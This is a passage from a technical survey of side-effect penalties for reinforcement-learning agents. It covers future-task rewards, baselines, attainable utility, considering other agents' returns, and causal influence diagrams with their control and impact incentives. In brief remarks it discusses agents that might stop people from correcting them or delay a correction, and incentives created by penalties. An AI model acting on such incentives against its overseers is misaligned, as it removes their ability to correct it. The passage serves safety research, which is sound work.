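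The milder weights also let the designer choose β from a wider range. In the toy room, with the reference agent included, the robot takes the detour for any β between about 0.25 and 19, compared with about 0.27 to 10 for relative reachability.

A widget machine has no final state, so the two methods differ only in scale, with λ = (1 − γ)β, but the scale matters. When permanent damage earned the machine an extra 0.1 per step, any penalty above 0.1 per step deterred it, whatever the discount factor. The future task reward also applies at every step, but it shrinks as γ approaches 1. Damage that removed every future task would reduce this reward by at most β in total, so to deter the machine, β would have to exceed 10 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.999.

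This follows from the formula's assumptions. At γ = 0.99, the machine collects its extra 0.1 about a hundred times on average before the current task stops, while the future task gives a reward only once, when the machine reaches its goal.

### Does the derivation justify the reference agent?

Turner and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result. They describe a game in which the designer knows the true reward function and the agent doesn't. At each step, there is a probability *p* that the designer reveals it. Until then, the agent does best by maximizing the following reward, with (1 − p)γ as its discount factor:

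R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V_R(s)]

The averages run over all the reward functions the designer might have in mind, and V_R(s) is the optimal value of *s* under the reward function *R*. The first term is the agent's best guess at the reward now, and the second is its ability to do well once it learns the true reward function. Turner and colleagues note that the 2020 method is approximately a special case in which each possible reward function rewards a single goal state.

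This supports the idea that an agent unsure of its future tasks should keep its options open, but it doesn't support the reference agent. R′ contains no comparison with a baseline, so an agent that maximized it would hold on to the diner's plate. Turner and colleagues also write the reward in a form that subtracts a baseline value, but that value is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. Using a reference agent depends on a separate judgement that the agent shouldn't prevent losses it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues warn that maximizing the agent's own abilities may be a bad idea when people share its environment, because the agent might stop them from correcting it.

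### Results in five small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. One was the sushi belt, changed so that the route that interferes with the dish is longer than the direct one. Another had a vase on the shortest path, and a third was the puzzle in which a box can get stuck in a corner. The last two were versions of Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes. They had two or three boxes and as many coins, and the agent earned a reward of 1 for each coin. The quickest way to the coins was to push boxes into positions from which they could never return. Collecting a coin made it disappear, so the agent couldn't do its task without changing something irreversibly.

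The agents learned the auxiliary reward while exploring. They estimated it from a sample of 10 possible future tasks, and estimated the baseline from their experience of doing nothing. If an agent hadn't yet tried doing nothing in a state, it assumed that the state would stay the same. This worked about as well as giving the agents an exact model.

An exact version of the method calculated the value of each future task separately. It ran out of memory on the three-coin puzzle, so Krakovna and colleagues also trained a small neural network to estimate the value for any pair of state and goal. They sampled the network's training goals from a store of 100 states the agent had already visited.

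The exact agents trained for 50,000 episodes, or a million on the two-coin puzzle. The agents with the network trained for 50,000 episodes, or 100,000 on the coin puzzles. The table shows how often the agent interfered or caused a side effect per episode over the last 1,000 episodes, averaged over 10 runs for the exact agents and 50 for those with the network. Krakovna and colleagues give margins of 0.01 to 0.12 for the averages of the agents with the network.

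| Auxiliary reward | Sushi: interference | Vase: side effects | Box: side effects | Two coins: side effects | Three coins: side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
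| Future tasks, baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact version with a baseline behaved as intended in all four worlds where it could run. Without a baseline, it took the longer route to get the sushi off the belt in every episode, as the theory predicts. The reversibility reward failed whenever the task required an irreversible step. Once the agent had collected a coin, it had no auxiliary reward left to lose, so it pushed both boxes against the walls.

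The network version was less reliable. It still trapped about one box in four in the two-coin puzzle and one in three in the larger three-coin puzzle. Part of the variation may come from the auxiliary reward changing while the agent learns from it, but freezing that reward after initial exploration didn't help. The version that worked perfectly couldn't be used on the three-coin puzzle because the puzzle was too large, though it is far smaller than a factory.

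Lindner and colleagues describe the practical versions of both attainable utility and future tasks as sampling from relative reachability, because both use tasks of reaching particular states. The good results in these worlds are therefore stronger evidence for this family of measures than for future tasks in particular.

### Eggs, statues and other people

Two reviewers of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues doubted that anyone could choose the future tasks well. One asked whether an agent would ever use an egg for breakfast if it might need the egg for a cake later. A scarce resource always has some future use, so the agent might never act. The method's only protection against this is the weight β, which the designer has to set low enough for the agent to complete its current task. Setting β is therefore much the same problem as setting λ.

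The other reviewer imagined a robot in a museum, where every statue would seem to need its own future task. This is less of a problem if each goal is a complete state of the museum. Suppose there are fifty statues, each either intact or broken. Each statue is intact in half of all possible states, so breaking one makes half of the future goals unreachable. The chance that none of 10 randomly drawn goals requires that statue to be intact is one in 1,024. The objection would be stronger if a designer wrote the future tasks by hand.

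The reference agent also creates a problem when doing nothing leads to disaster. In *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, Schimpf and Fluri imagine a second AI that will soon destroy almost everything unless the first AI stops it. The reference agent does nothing, so in its world nearly every future goal becomes unreachable and the auxiliary reward falls to about zero. This happens even if the first AI stops the second, because the method keeps comparing the actual world with the one in which the first AI did nothing. From then on, the first AI maximizes its task reward without restraint.

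Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, but their argument follows directly from taking the smaller of two values. In a milder case, a robot diverts a flood from a house. The flood would have ruined all the furniture, so the robot loses nothing if it breaks that furniture afterwards.

The method also measures only what the agent could still do. A robot that keeps the only key to a workshop can carry out every future task there while everyone else is locked out. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) rewards the agent for the returns it expects others to earn after it has finished. One version caps each expected return at its value from the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains none for making them better off. The agent may still harm someone and do just enough good to make up for it.

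In these versions, the acting agent receives the reward for considering others only when it reaches a final state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that an agent that expects a bad result can delay it by never finishing. They prove that this won't happen if every step of the task has a negative reward, rewards aren't discounted and the agent can always finish. A widget machine earns reward at each step and has no final state, so it would never receive the reward for considering others. For agents that work at the same time, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues propose giving the acting agent a share of the others' rewards at every step, so that no agent has to finish.

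## Does that definition hold when future tasks also accumulate reward?

The future task reward allows any reward function for the current task, but each future task gives a reward only for reaching one goal state. The next user of the factory may want another machine that earns a point per widget, but the list of future tasks includes none that accumulate reward this way.

Krakovna and colleagues expected combinations of these simple tasks to cover most others. Two conference reviewers of their paper objected. One wrote that the method "only works with binary goal-based rewards for deterministic environments", and the other asked whether the proof would hold for more complex rewards. Krakovna and colleagues replied that their formula needs a distance to the goal, which a task without a goal doesn't have, and that a general formula would be much messier. They did not consider the restriction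 a significant limitation.

### A longer trip

Combining tasks in this way shows whether a future task is still *possible*. If the task accumulates reward, its value also depends on how quickly the agent can do it.

Suppose a future task is to carry parts from a store to an assembly line, which takes four steps. The widget machine has left a pallet in the aisle that nobody can move, so the trip now takes five. With γ = 0.99, the value of a single delivery falls from 0.99⁴ = 0.961 to 0.99⁵ = 0.951, or about 1%. If the task instead gives 1 for every delivery, and each trip starts as soon as the last one ends, its value with a clear aisle is

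0.99⁴ + 0.99⁸ + 0.99¹² + … = 0.99⁴ / (1 − 0.99⁴) ≈ 24.4

With the pallet in the way, the same sum gives 0.99⁵ / (1 − 0.99⁵) ≈ 19.4, a loss of 20%, because the agent now makes four deliveries in the time it used to make five.

Multiplying the weight β by twenty would not correct this, because it would also multiply the penalty for every other side effect. Suppose the machine had instead locked a door that takes ten steps to open and then stays open:

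| State of the factory | One delivery | A point for every delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle clear, door open | 0.961 | 24.4 |
| Pallet in the aisle | 0.951 (1% less) | 19.4 (20% less) |
| Door locked | 0.869 (10% less) | 22.0 (10% less) |

The locked door is about ten times as bad as the pallet when the task is a single delivery, but about half as bad when the task rewards every delivery.

The method would still penalize the pallet, but for another reason. Each goal in the method is a complete state of the factory, so a pallet that nobody can move rules out every goal in which the aisle is clear. A permanent scratch on the floor would rule out just as many goals without slowing anyone down, so the penalty reflects the pallet's permanence, not the lost deliveries.

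### Extending the minimum to any reward function

The proof that the method avoids interference can work without goal states. The argument below is an inference from that proof, and Krakovna and colleagues did not publish it.

Let *r* be any reward function and V_r(s) its optimal value from state *s*. After *T* steps the agent is in state s_T, and the initial inaction baseline is s′_T. Score each future task by the smaller of its two values:

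min( V_r(s_T), V_r(s′_T) ) ≤ V_r(s′_T)

The rest of the proof is the same as for goal-state tasks, so in a deterministic world no policy earns more auxiliary reward in total than the baseline policy. The argument needs finite values and, like the original proof, assumes that no state is final. The result holds whether *r* rewards the agent once or at every step.

For example, suppose a shelf is about to collapse into the aisle and lengthen every delivery to five steps. An agent that props up the shelf keeps the value of the delivery task at 24.4, but the baseline value is 19.4. The score is therefore 19.4 whether or not the agent props up the shelf, so it gains nothing by interfering. If the shelf would have stayed up and the agent knocks it down, the score falls from 24.4 to 19.4.

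This extension loses part of the original justification. When tasks have goal states, the minimum follows from requiring whichever agent reaches the goal first to wait for the other. A task that keeps accumulating reward has no goal state to wait in, so the designer has to choose the minimum directly instead of deriving it.

The rule has a precedent in a general formula that Krakovna and colleagues wrote in 2018 for penalties that add up differences in value over any set of reward functions. Subtracting a truncated difference from the baseline value gives the minimum of the two values, so the extension is equivalent to an attainable utility penalty with truncated differences and the initial inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also averages losses across several value functions, but measures them against the stepwise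 baseline.

### A common scale and a choice of tasks

Goal-state tasks are all worth between 0 and 1, so their values are easy to average. But a task that gives a reward of 1 at every step can be worth 100 when γ = 0.99. The pallet lowers the value of a single delivery by about 0.01 and the value of repeated deliveries by about 5. If the designer weights both tasks equally, the loss on repeated deliveries counts about 500 times as much in the average. Measuring that task's reward in different units would change the ratio.

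The scores can be rescaled in at least two ways, though neither is obviously right. The first divides each score by the task's baseline value, so the pallet reduces the value of a single delivery by 1% and of repeated deliveries by 20%. The proof still works because the agent can't change the initial inaction baseline in a deterministic world, but tasks with a baseline value of zero have to be left out. The second divides by the largest value each task could have, which is 1 for a single delivery and 100 for a reward at every step. The losses are then about 0.01 and 0.05, so repeated deliveries count five times as much as a single one, instead of twenty times as much under the first method.

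*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* generalizes attainable utility further by replacing the values with arbitrary scoring functions. Its method also adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often the agent violates its limits. Adjusting λ helps set the overall weight of the penalty, but not how much one future task should count relative to another.

The designer also has to choose a distribution over reward functions. For goal-state tasks, making every state equally likely is a natural default, but there are infinitely many reward functions. One option is to draw each state's reward at random between 0 and 1. But if the agent can stand still, the best policy is then usually to walk to a state with a high reward and stay there. A pallet that delays the agent by one step therefore reduces its total reward by roughly 1% at most, as it did for a single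 delivery.

So allowing cumulative rewards is not enough to penalize the slower deliveries the pallet causes. The designer also has to include tasks with repeated trips, which requires some idea of what people will use the factory for. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of future tasks to later work and suggested learning it from human feedback.

### An objective revealed later

The game that Turner and colleagues proposed in 2022 already allows future tasks with cumulative reward, because the true reward function can be any function of the state. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and the designer announces the true one at a random time *t*. Turner and colleagues compare the agent to an Uber driver without a passenger, who benefits from waiting somewhere convenient for many likely customers.

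Before the announcement, the expected reward in a state is the average R̄(s) over all the possible functions, so the agent's early actions should maximize

E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗV̄(sₜ) ]

Here V̄(s) is the average optimal value of state *s* over the possible reward functions. This is the main result, without a constant factor.

Whether the agent leaves the pallet in the aisle depends on whether the future task rewards every delivery or only one. Suppose leaving it there earns the agent an extra 1 in total before the designer makes the announcement at step 10. The true objective has a 50% chance of involving deliveries, and otherwise the pallet makes no difference. If the objective rewards every delivery, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰ × 5 ≈ 2.2, so the agent keeps the aisle clear. If it rewards only one delivery, the expected loss is about 0.004, so the agent leaves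 the pallet there.

The result also relates the penalty weight to the probability *p* that the designer makes the announcement at each step. If *p* is constant, the weight on preserving future value is p/(1 − p). A designer who expects to correct the agent after about 100 steps would set *p* to 0.01, which gives a weight of about 0.01. If the designer will never correct the agent, *p* and the weight are both 0, so the designer has no reason to preserve the agent's abilities.

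Turner and colleagues did not derive any existing penalty as a solution to the game. They wrote that choosing the baseline and the type of difference "remains more of an art than a science". They also assumed that the agent's actions don't affect the time of the announcement, so the agent in the game can't delay or avoid a correction.

### Testing agents on objectives they never saw

Turner and colleagues used the game to score agents in two small grid worlds. One was the puzzle with the box that can get stuck in a corner. In the other, the agent can bump into a person pacing back and forth. Reaching the goal did not end the episode, so the agents could collect reward for many steps. To stop this reward from outweighing the penalty, Turner and colleagues multiplied the reward by 1 − γ, which was 0.004.

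The experiment compared an agent with no penalty to one with an attainable utility penalty based on 20 random auxiliary rewards. Each agent acted for 10 steps without knowing the true objective. Its score was the reward it had earned under that objective, plus the discounted value of acting optimally from then on. The table shows the penalized agent's score minus the unpenalized agent's.

| True objective | Box | Person |
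|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions, mean difference | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| The same functions, median difference | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Share of them on which the penalized agent did better | 78% | 49% |
| 1 for being at the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The reverse of that objective | −2 | −20 |

For comparison, 1 point at every step forever is worth 250 at the discount factor the researchers used. The differences of 472 and 495 are large but unsurprising, since the researchers designed the penalty to pass these two tests. The last row is more informative, as it shows that the penalized agent lost little even when the true objective was the opposite of the intended one. A designer who had got the objective badly wrong could therefore still have corrected it.

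On random objectives, the penalty helped in the box world but made almost no difference in the world with the person. Turner and colleagues were unsure why. Avoiding the person was worth 495 under an objective that penalized the collision, but close to nothing under a typical random one. A designer who used random objectives to represent what people want would have had little reason to prefer the agent that avoided the person.

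### Counting what other people can still do

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the future-task and attainable-utility methods both protect the agent's *own* options. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues instead protect other people's returns. They start from a remark by Amodei's group that people want to avoid side effects mainly because side effects harm others.

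Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* that the 2020 method assumes future rewards come only from completing a task. Their own formula doesn't need that assumption. The agent has a probability distribution over value functions, which may belong to one person or to many. Besides the version that caps each return, they tried rewarding the agent for the plain average of the others' expected returns and for the lowest of them. A "caring coefficient" sets the weight of this extra reward.

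Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested the average version in a simulated kitchen that two agents use one after the other. They compared it with an agent that had no extra reward and with one that preserved its own ability to do the next agent's task. The latter resembled the method of Krakovna and colleagues, but without a baseline. Each cell gives the extra steps the first agent took, followed by the extra steps the next agent needed.

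| Kitchen test | No extra reward | Own future ability | Others' returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad: close the fridge so the food keeps | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut: the next agent has an allergy | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt: the next agent is shorter | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies: the next agent needs a hot oven | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

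The two methods led to different behavior only when the agents differed from each other. For example, an agent without an allergy wiped the kitchen down but didn't disinfect it, because wiping was enough for its own future cooking, and a tall agent put the salt back on the top shelf. In the cookie test, both methods made the first agent preheat the oven for the next one, because neither had a cap to stop it from earning reward for improvements.

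In another test, six agents with separate entrances all wanted to play with a doll. When the first agent maximized the others' average return, it left the doll near most of them. When it maximized their lowest return, it left the doll closer to the furthest agent. With the cap, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent. When it considered only its own future ability, it left the doll at its own entrance.

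An agent that cares about one person can also obstruct another. In a third test, the shortest path to an exit crossed a garden whose owner lost 20 reward each time someone walked through it. With a caring coefficient of 1 for the owner, the first agent walked around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it gave up 50 of its own reward to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take the longer path too.

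In the first version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tested their method for agents that work at the same time, which gives the first agent a share of the second's reward at every step. Both needed the only key to a workshop to make a box. The first agent's choices depended on the size of its share:

| Share of the second agent's reward | What the first agent did | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
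|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | waited for the second agent to go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key meant a loss of 1 for the first agent but spared the second agent a loss of 90, so even a tiny share was enough to make the first agent return it. A share above 1 only moved the delay from one agent to the other. Each agent's task still ended once it had made a box and left, so this result doesn't show how the method handles other agents whose rewards accumulate indefinitely. The experiments also used no discounting, and without it the value of an endless stream of rewards can be infinite.

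### Whose future return?

| Method | Whose return it protects | On which future tasks | Comparison with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future task reward | the agent's own | reaching goal states | no credit above the baseline |
| Attainable utility | the agent's own | a chosen set of reward functions | penalizes gains and losses |
| Objective revealed later | the agent's own, for the designer's purposes | any reward function the designer may announce | none that affects its choices |
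| *Be Considerate* | other agents' | whatever those agents are trying to do | optional cap at the starting state |

An agent can protect its own abilities without knowing anything about other people, and doing so also protects those people if they have the same abilities and access. If they differ from the agent, considering them directly works better, but the agent has to know what they want and can do. In the experiments, it knew this exactly or chose among a few possibilities. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to obtain a realistic distribution over such possibilities, and warned that a wrong one could lead the agent to harm people it was supposed to help. They also noted that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales, which is an old problem in philosophy. The garden owner's loss of 20 outweighed a few extra steps only because the researchers chose those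 numbers.

They also tried a version that needs less information. It counts how many of the other agents could still use a particular skill, such as fetching a parcel from a locked room. The first agent left the key where 40% of the others could reach it when its caring coefficient was 1, where 80% could when it was 5, and where all of them could when it was 25. This version avoids the problem of scale, because each agent either can or can't fetch a parcel. But like goal-state tasks, it doesn't count the harm from a pallet that makes every trip longer, because the agents can still fetch parcels.

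Even a complete list of what people can do may leave out what they know. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, extended an existing method to avoid some effects on people's knowledge and beliefs, but they consider the general problem unsolved.

The minimum rule can also protect other people's returns, because the inequality behind it holds for any function of the state. This matters when people and the agent work at the same time. Suppose a diner will earn 1 by eating a meal, so his expected future return is 1 at the start and 0 once he has eaten. If the cap is the value from the starting state and the agent earns the extra reward at every step, the agent can earn more by withholding the plate so that the diner never finishes the meal. With the initial inaction baseline, the diner has already eaten in the comparison world, so the cap falls to 0 and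 withholding the plate earns nothing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues left baselines other than the starting state to future work.

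## What do causal influence diagrams show about side effects?

The penalties described so far measure how much an agent changes the world, whether or not the changes help it earn reward. A widget machine that strips other machines for parts uses those parts to make widgets, but a machine that works fast and splashes paint gains nothing from the splashed paint. A causal influence diagram (CID), a graph of an agent's decisions and their consequences, helps distinguish these two cases, sometimes before anyone has taken measurements in the factory.

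### Drawing a decision

Google DeepMind (2022) illustrates the idea with a mouse that stands between two squares, one of which holds cheese. One arrow runs from the mouse's decision (left or right) to its new position, and another runs from the position to whether it gets the cheese. The position has its own node because the mouse may slip and end up on the wrong side.

A causal influence diagram (CID) has three kinds of node: squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its utilities, and circles for all other variables, called chance variables. An arrow into a circle or a diamond stands for a possible direct influence. An arrow from a variable into a square means the agent knows that variable's value when it makes the decision. Arrows never form a loop, and none leaves a diamond. The agent chooses a policy that maximises the expected sum of all the diamonds.

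*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) draws a three-step Markov decision process as a causal influence diagram. The states S₁, S₂ and S₃ are circles in a row, and the actions A₁ and A₂ are squares. S₂ has arrows from S₁ and A₁, and S₃ has arrows from S₂ and A₂. Each state also has an arrow to its own reward, R₁, R₂ or R₃, drawn as a diamond, and the agent maximises R₁ + R₂ + R₃. Its first action can therefore affect R₂ through S₂, and R₃ through S₂ and S₃, while its second action can affect only R₃. A widget machine's diagram would have the same structure but many more steps. In a goal-state task, only one of the rewards would ever be nonzero.

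The graph shows which variables can influence which, but not how. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) specifies how with a structural causal influence model (SCIM). In a SCIM, every node except the decisions has a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it and its own random input. A decision has no function until the agent picks a policy. The policy and the random inputs then determine every variable's value, so anyone with the model can change one decision, keep the random inputs fixed, and compute what would have happened instead.

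### Control as a means to reward

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can influence X and doing so would change its utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) points out that an earlier definition required only that the agent would benefit from setting X. By that definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way to do so.

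The definition uses a counterfactual inside another counterfactual. Let X_d be the value X would take if the agent made some other decision *d*. Let U(X_d) be the total utility if X took that value while the agent's actual decision still determined everything that doesn't depend on X. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision *d* gives

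E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

where both averages are conditional on what the agent observes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, who write for a research group called the Causal Incentives Working Group, explain this by imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the agent's utility, the incentive exists.

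A CID allows an instrumental control incentive on X only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Otherwise, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect any utility node.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects. If no utility depends on a variable X, there is no instrumental control incentive on X, even if every optimal policy changes X in the same way. The original term was "control incentive". *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* says that "instrumental" was added to distinguish this incentive from control that arises as a side effect.

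### Effects that come with the best policy

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an impact incentive to cover the effects that the other concept omits. In one example, a system recommends videos and earns reward for clicks. If the videos that users already want to click on happen to be persuasive, the system changes users' opinions, even though it earns nothing for doing so.

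The definition needs a baseline policy π′, a distance δ and a threshold *c* above zero, much as an impact penalty needs a baseline and a deviation measure. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π satisfies

δ(X under π, X under π′) > c

for some setting of the random inputs, which are the same on both sides. The graphical test requires the decision to have a path to X and a path to some utility, but the second path doesn't have to go through X. It is still necessary, because if the decision could not affect any utility, every policy would be optimal, including the baseline policy.

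The word "every" makes this definition narrower than the usual idea of a side effect, although Carey doesn't discuss this. If the widget machine gains nothing by knocking over a shelf, one optimal policy leaves the shelf standing. Knocking it over is clearly a side effect, but there is no impact incentive relative to a baseline that also leaves the shelf standing. Impact incentives cover only changes that the agent cannot avoid without losing reward, which is close to how Lindner and colleagues define a side effect.

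### A vase on and off the path to reward

In the toy vase room, the robot makes one decision, whether to walk straight or take the detour. One arrow runs from this decision to the vase, and another path runs through the travel time to the reward. The straight path is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.81, so the only optimal policy breaks the vase.

In the diagram, no arrow leaves the vase, so no path to the reward runs through it, and the robot has no instrumental control incentive on it. The robot does have an impact incentive on the vase, relative to a baseline policy of taking the detour. Even if the values 0.9 and 0.81 are wrong, the robot can affect the vase only as a side effect, as long as no reward depends on it.

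Now suppose the robot keeps carrying parts past a vase that slows it down. Breaking the vase takes time, so the first trip gives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. Every later trip gives 1 if the vase is broken and 0.9 if it is whole. The robot can choose to break the vase only on the first trip, and the rewards aren't discounted. This case is inferred from the definitions, with made-up numbers, and doesn't come from the papers that introduced those definitions.

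| Number of trips | Total if the robot goes round the vase | Total if it breaks the vase | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | go round |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | go round |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.7 | equal |
| 5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | break it |
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.7 | break it |

From the second trip on, a path runs from the decision through the vase to a reward. With five or more trips, the robot breaks the vase as a means of speeding up its later work. With two trips, it already has an instrumental control incentive on the vase, because its total reward would be 2 instead of 1.9 if the vase were broken even though the robot had chosen to go round it. The robot still goes round the vase, because this gain of 0.1 is less than the 0.3 it would lose by breaking it.

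An agent that collects rewards for longer therefore tends to have fewer pure side effects. The vase is a pure side effect only if no future reward depends on it, and each additional reward might. The dependence can also be indirect. For example, shards in the aisle might slow the robot next week, or the owner might be out buying a new vase when the robot needs a repair.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about how far ahead an agent looks. Its training method gives an agent its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval of each action, and never the rewards of later steps. At step *i*, an ordinary agent has control incentives on every state and reward from that step to the end, while one trained with this method has them only on the current state, reward and approval. In the example with ten trips, a robot that counted only the current trip would go round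 the vase. But in the toy room it would still break the vase to save a step, because looking less far ahead removes a reason to use the vase but not a reason to walk through it.

These conclusions hold only if the vase has its own node in the diagram. In the three-step diagram, the vase would be part of each state, and every state has an arrow to a reward, so there would be a path through the state as a whole and the test couldn't rule out anything about the vase. To apply the test to vases, floors and shelves, a designer has to give each its own node and know what depends on it.

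### What happens when a penalty joins the diagram

An impact penalty is an additional utility node with a negative value. In the toy room, the designer can add this node, drawn as a diamond, with one arrow from the actual vase and another from the vase in the comparison world. This creates a path from the robot's decision through the vase to a utility.

Carey points out that if a policy affects a variable and the designer applies an impact measure to that variable, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on it and will try to keep it near its baseline value. The penalty in the toy room is meant to create this incentive. A one-time penalty of 0.2 for breaking the vase lowers the value of the straight path to 0.7, so the robot takes the detour.

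The same path can also lead to interference, though this is an inference from Carey's result. Suppose a child is about to break the vase, and the robot, which has no other task, could prevent this by locking the door. The deviation is 1 if the vase's state differs from its state in the comparison world. As on the sushi belt, a starting-state baseline gives the robot a reason to interfere, but an initial inaction baseline doesn't. Without the penalty node, the robot would have no reason to lock the door.

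However, the test for an instrumental control incentive cannot distinguish the penalty that causes interference from the one that prevents it. Both diagrams contain the path through the vase, and the incentive exists in both because changing the vase would change the penalty. The penalties differ in whether the comparison vase also depends on the child. A complete diagram would show this dependence as an arrow from the child to the comparison vase, but the test covers only paths that start from the robot's decision.

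Penalties such as relative reachability and attainable utility depend on the whole state, which makes the effect much broader. Every variable that the state records and the agent can affect may then have a path to the penalty. A penalty meant to discourage side effects therefore gives the agent a reason to control the variables it protects. Offsetting happens through the same path, since an agent that puts a rescued vase back on the belt is controlling the vase to lower its penalty.

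Carey considers this kind of control acceptable in some cases. Political content creators might push a recommender's users towards extremism, and the designers might want the system to defend the users by suppressing that content. A penalty that holds opinions near a baseline gives the system a reason to suppress it. Krakovna and colleagues would call this interference. It is a good idea when people want the variable held in place. If they only want the agent not to exploit the variable, Carey recommends a path-specific objective, which counts only the reward an action earns along permitted causal paths and leaves opinions free to drift.

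### What a path proves

If the graph has no path from the decision through X to a utility, no SCIM with that graph has an instrumental control incentive on X, whatever its functions and probabilities. If there is such a path, at least one SCIM with that graph does. The proof constructs one by making each node on the path copy the node before it and setting every other variable to zero. In a real factory, the influence along the path may be tiny or absent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues conclude that a diagram can establish only the absence of instrumental goals, "never their presence".

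Carey adds that nobody has yet established how often an incentive exists when the graph allows it. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. In the delivery example, the diagram is the same for any gain per trip, but the robot's behaviour depends on whether the gains add up to more than 0.3.

The graph alone gives a designer little protection against side effects beyond keeping the vase out of the robot's reach. The instrumental test can show that the robot won't use the vase as a means, but the robot could still smash a vase it has no use for. The test for an impact incentive can rule one out only if the robot can't affect the vase at all, or can't affect its own utility.

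#### Many decisions

The proofs cover a single decision, but an agent that collects reward over time makes many. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the proofs to such an agent. The designer can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but then the diagram no longer shows at which step an incentive arises. The designer can also study one step and assume that the other steps follow fixed policies, although in practice those policies might adapt.

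Carey uses a lock that opens at 9, 9 to show why the other steps matter. An agent that sets the first digit to 9 has an incentive to control the second, but an agent that sets it to 8 does not, because it can no longer open the lock. Carey therefore defines four versions of each incentive, which differ in whether the incentive must exist under all policies for the other steps or only some, and in whether only optimal policies count. To rule out all four, a designer can redraw every other decision as a chance node and apply the single-decision test. A vase with no path to any later reward therefore gives the agent no instrumental control incentive at any step.

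*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) uses an older concept, strategic reliance, to describe how decisions in a SCIM depend on each other. One decision relies on another if changing the policy for the other can change which choices are optimal for the first. The lock's second digit relies on its first, because 3 is as good as any other digit after an 8, but another digit is better after a 9.

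#### The same machine drawn twice

The result can also depend on what the designer draws as the agent. Carey uses an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which a program uses Q-learning, a method that estimates the return of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the designer draws the program as an agent that acts to obtain reward, the next state lies on a path to the agent's utility. If the designer draws only the part that picks the action, with the estimate as its utility, the next state has no path to utility because the estimate depends on the present state and the action. Any change to the next state then counts as only a side effect.

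The program and the damage it might do are the same in both diagrams. Carey warns that the program's influence on the next state may be "finely-tuned" to its objective even in the diagram with no instrumental control incentive. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a similar problem with an actor-critic system, in which one component chooses actions and another scores them. The first component behaves as though it were trying to control the state, although it doesn't meet the single-agent definition. Damage to a vase can therefore look like a pure side effect because the designer counted too little of the system as the agent.

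### Intended and unintended effects

An incentive describes what optimal policies could gain, but not why an agent chose one policy over another. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) addresses that question. In its example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were certain to receive it anyway. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it.

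Formally, an agent that follows π intends the outcome of X if some alternative policy π̂ would do at least as well once X is guaranteed to come out the same:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with X as it would be under π]

Here X can be a set of outcomes, provided that no smaller set satisfies the condition. This allows an action to have several reasons. In another example, Alice donates to charity to help people, impress her friends and reduce her tax, and no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. The minimal set contains all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

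The following results are inferred from the definition by applying the condition to the vase. In each row, the alternative is the route the robot didn't take.

| Case | What the robot does | Its total | Alternative's total with the same vase outcome | Does it intend that outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy room | breaks the vase | 0.9 | 0.81 | no |
| Toy room with a penalty of 0.2 | spares the vase | 0.81 | 0.9 | yes |
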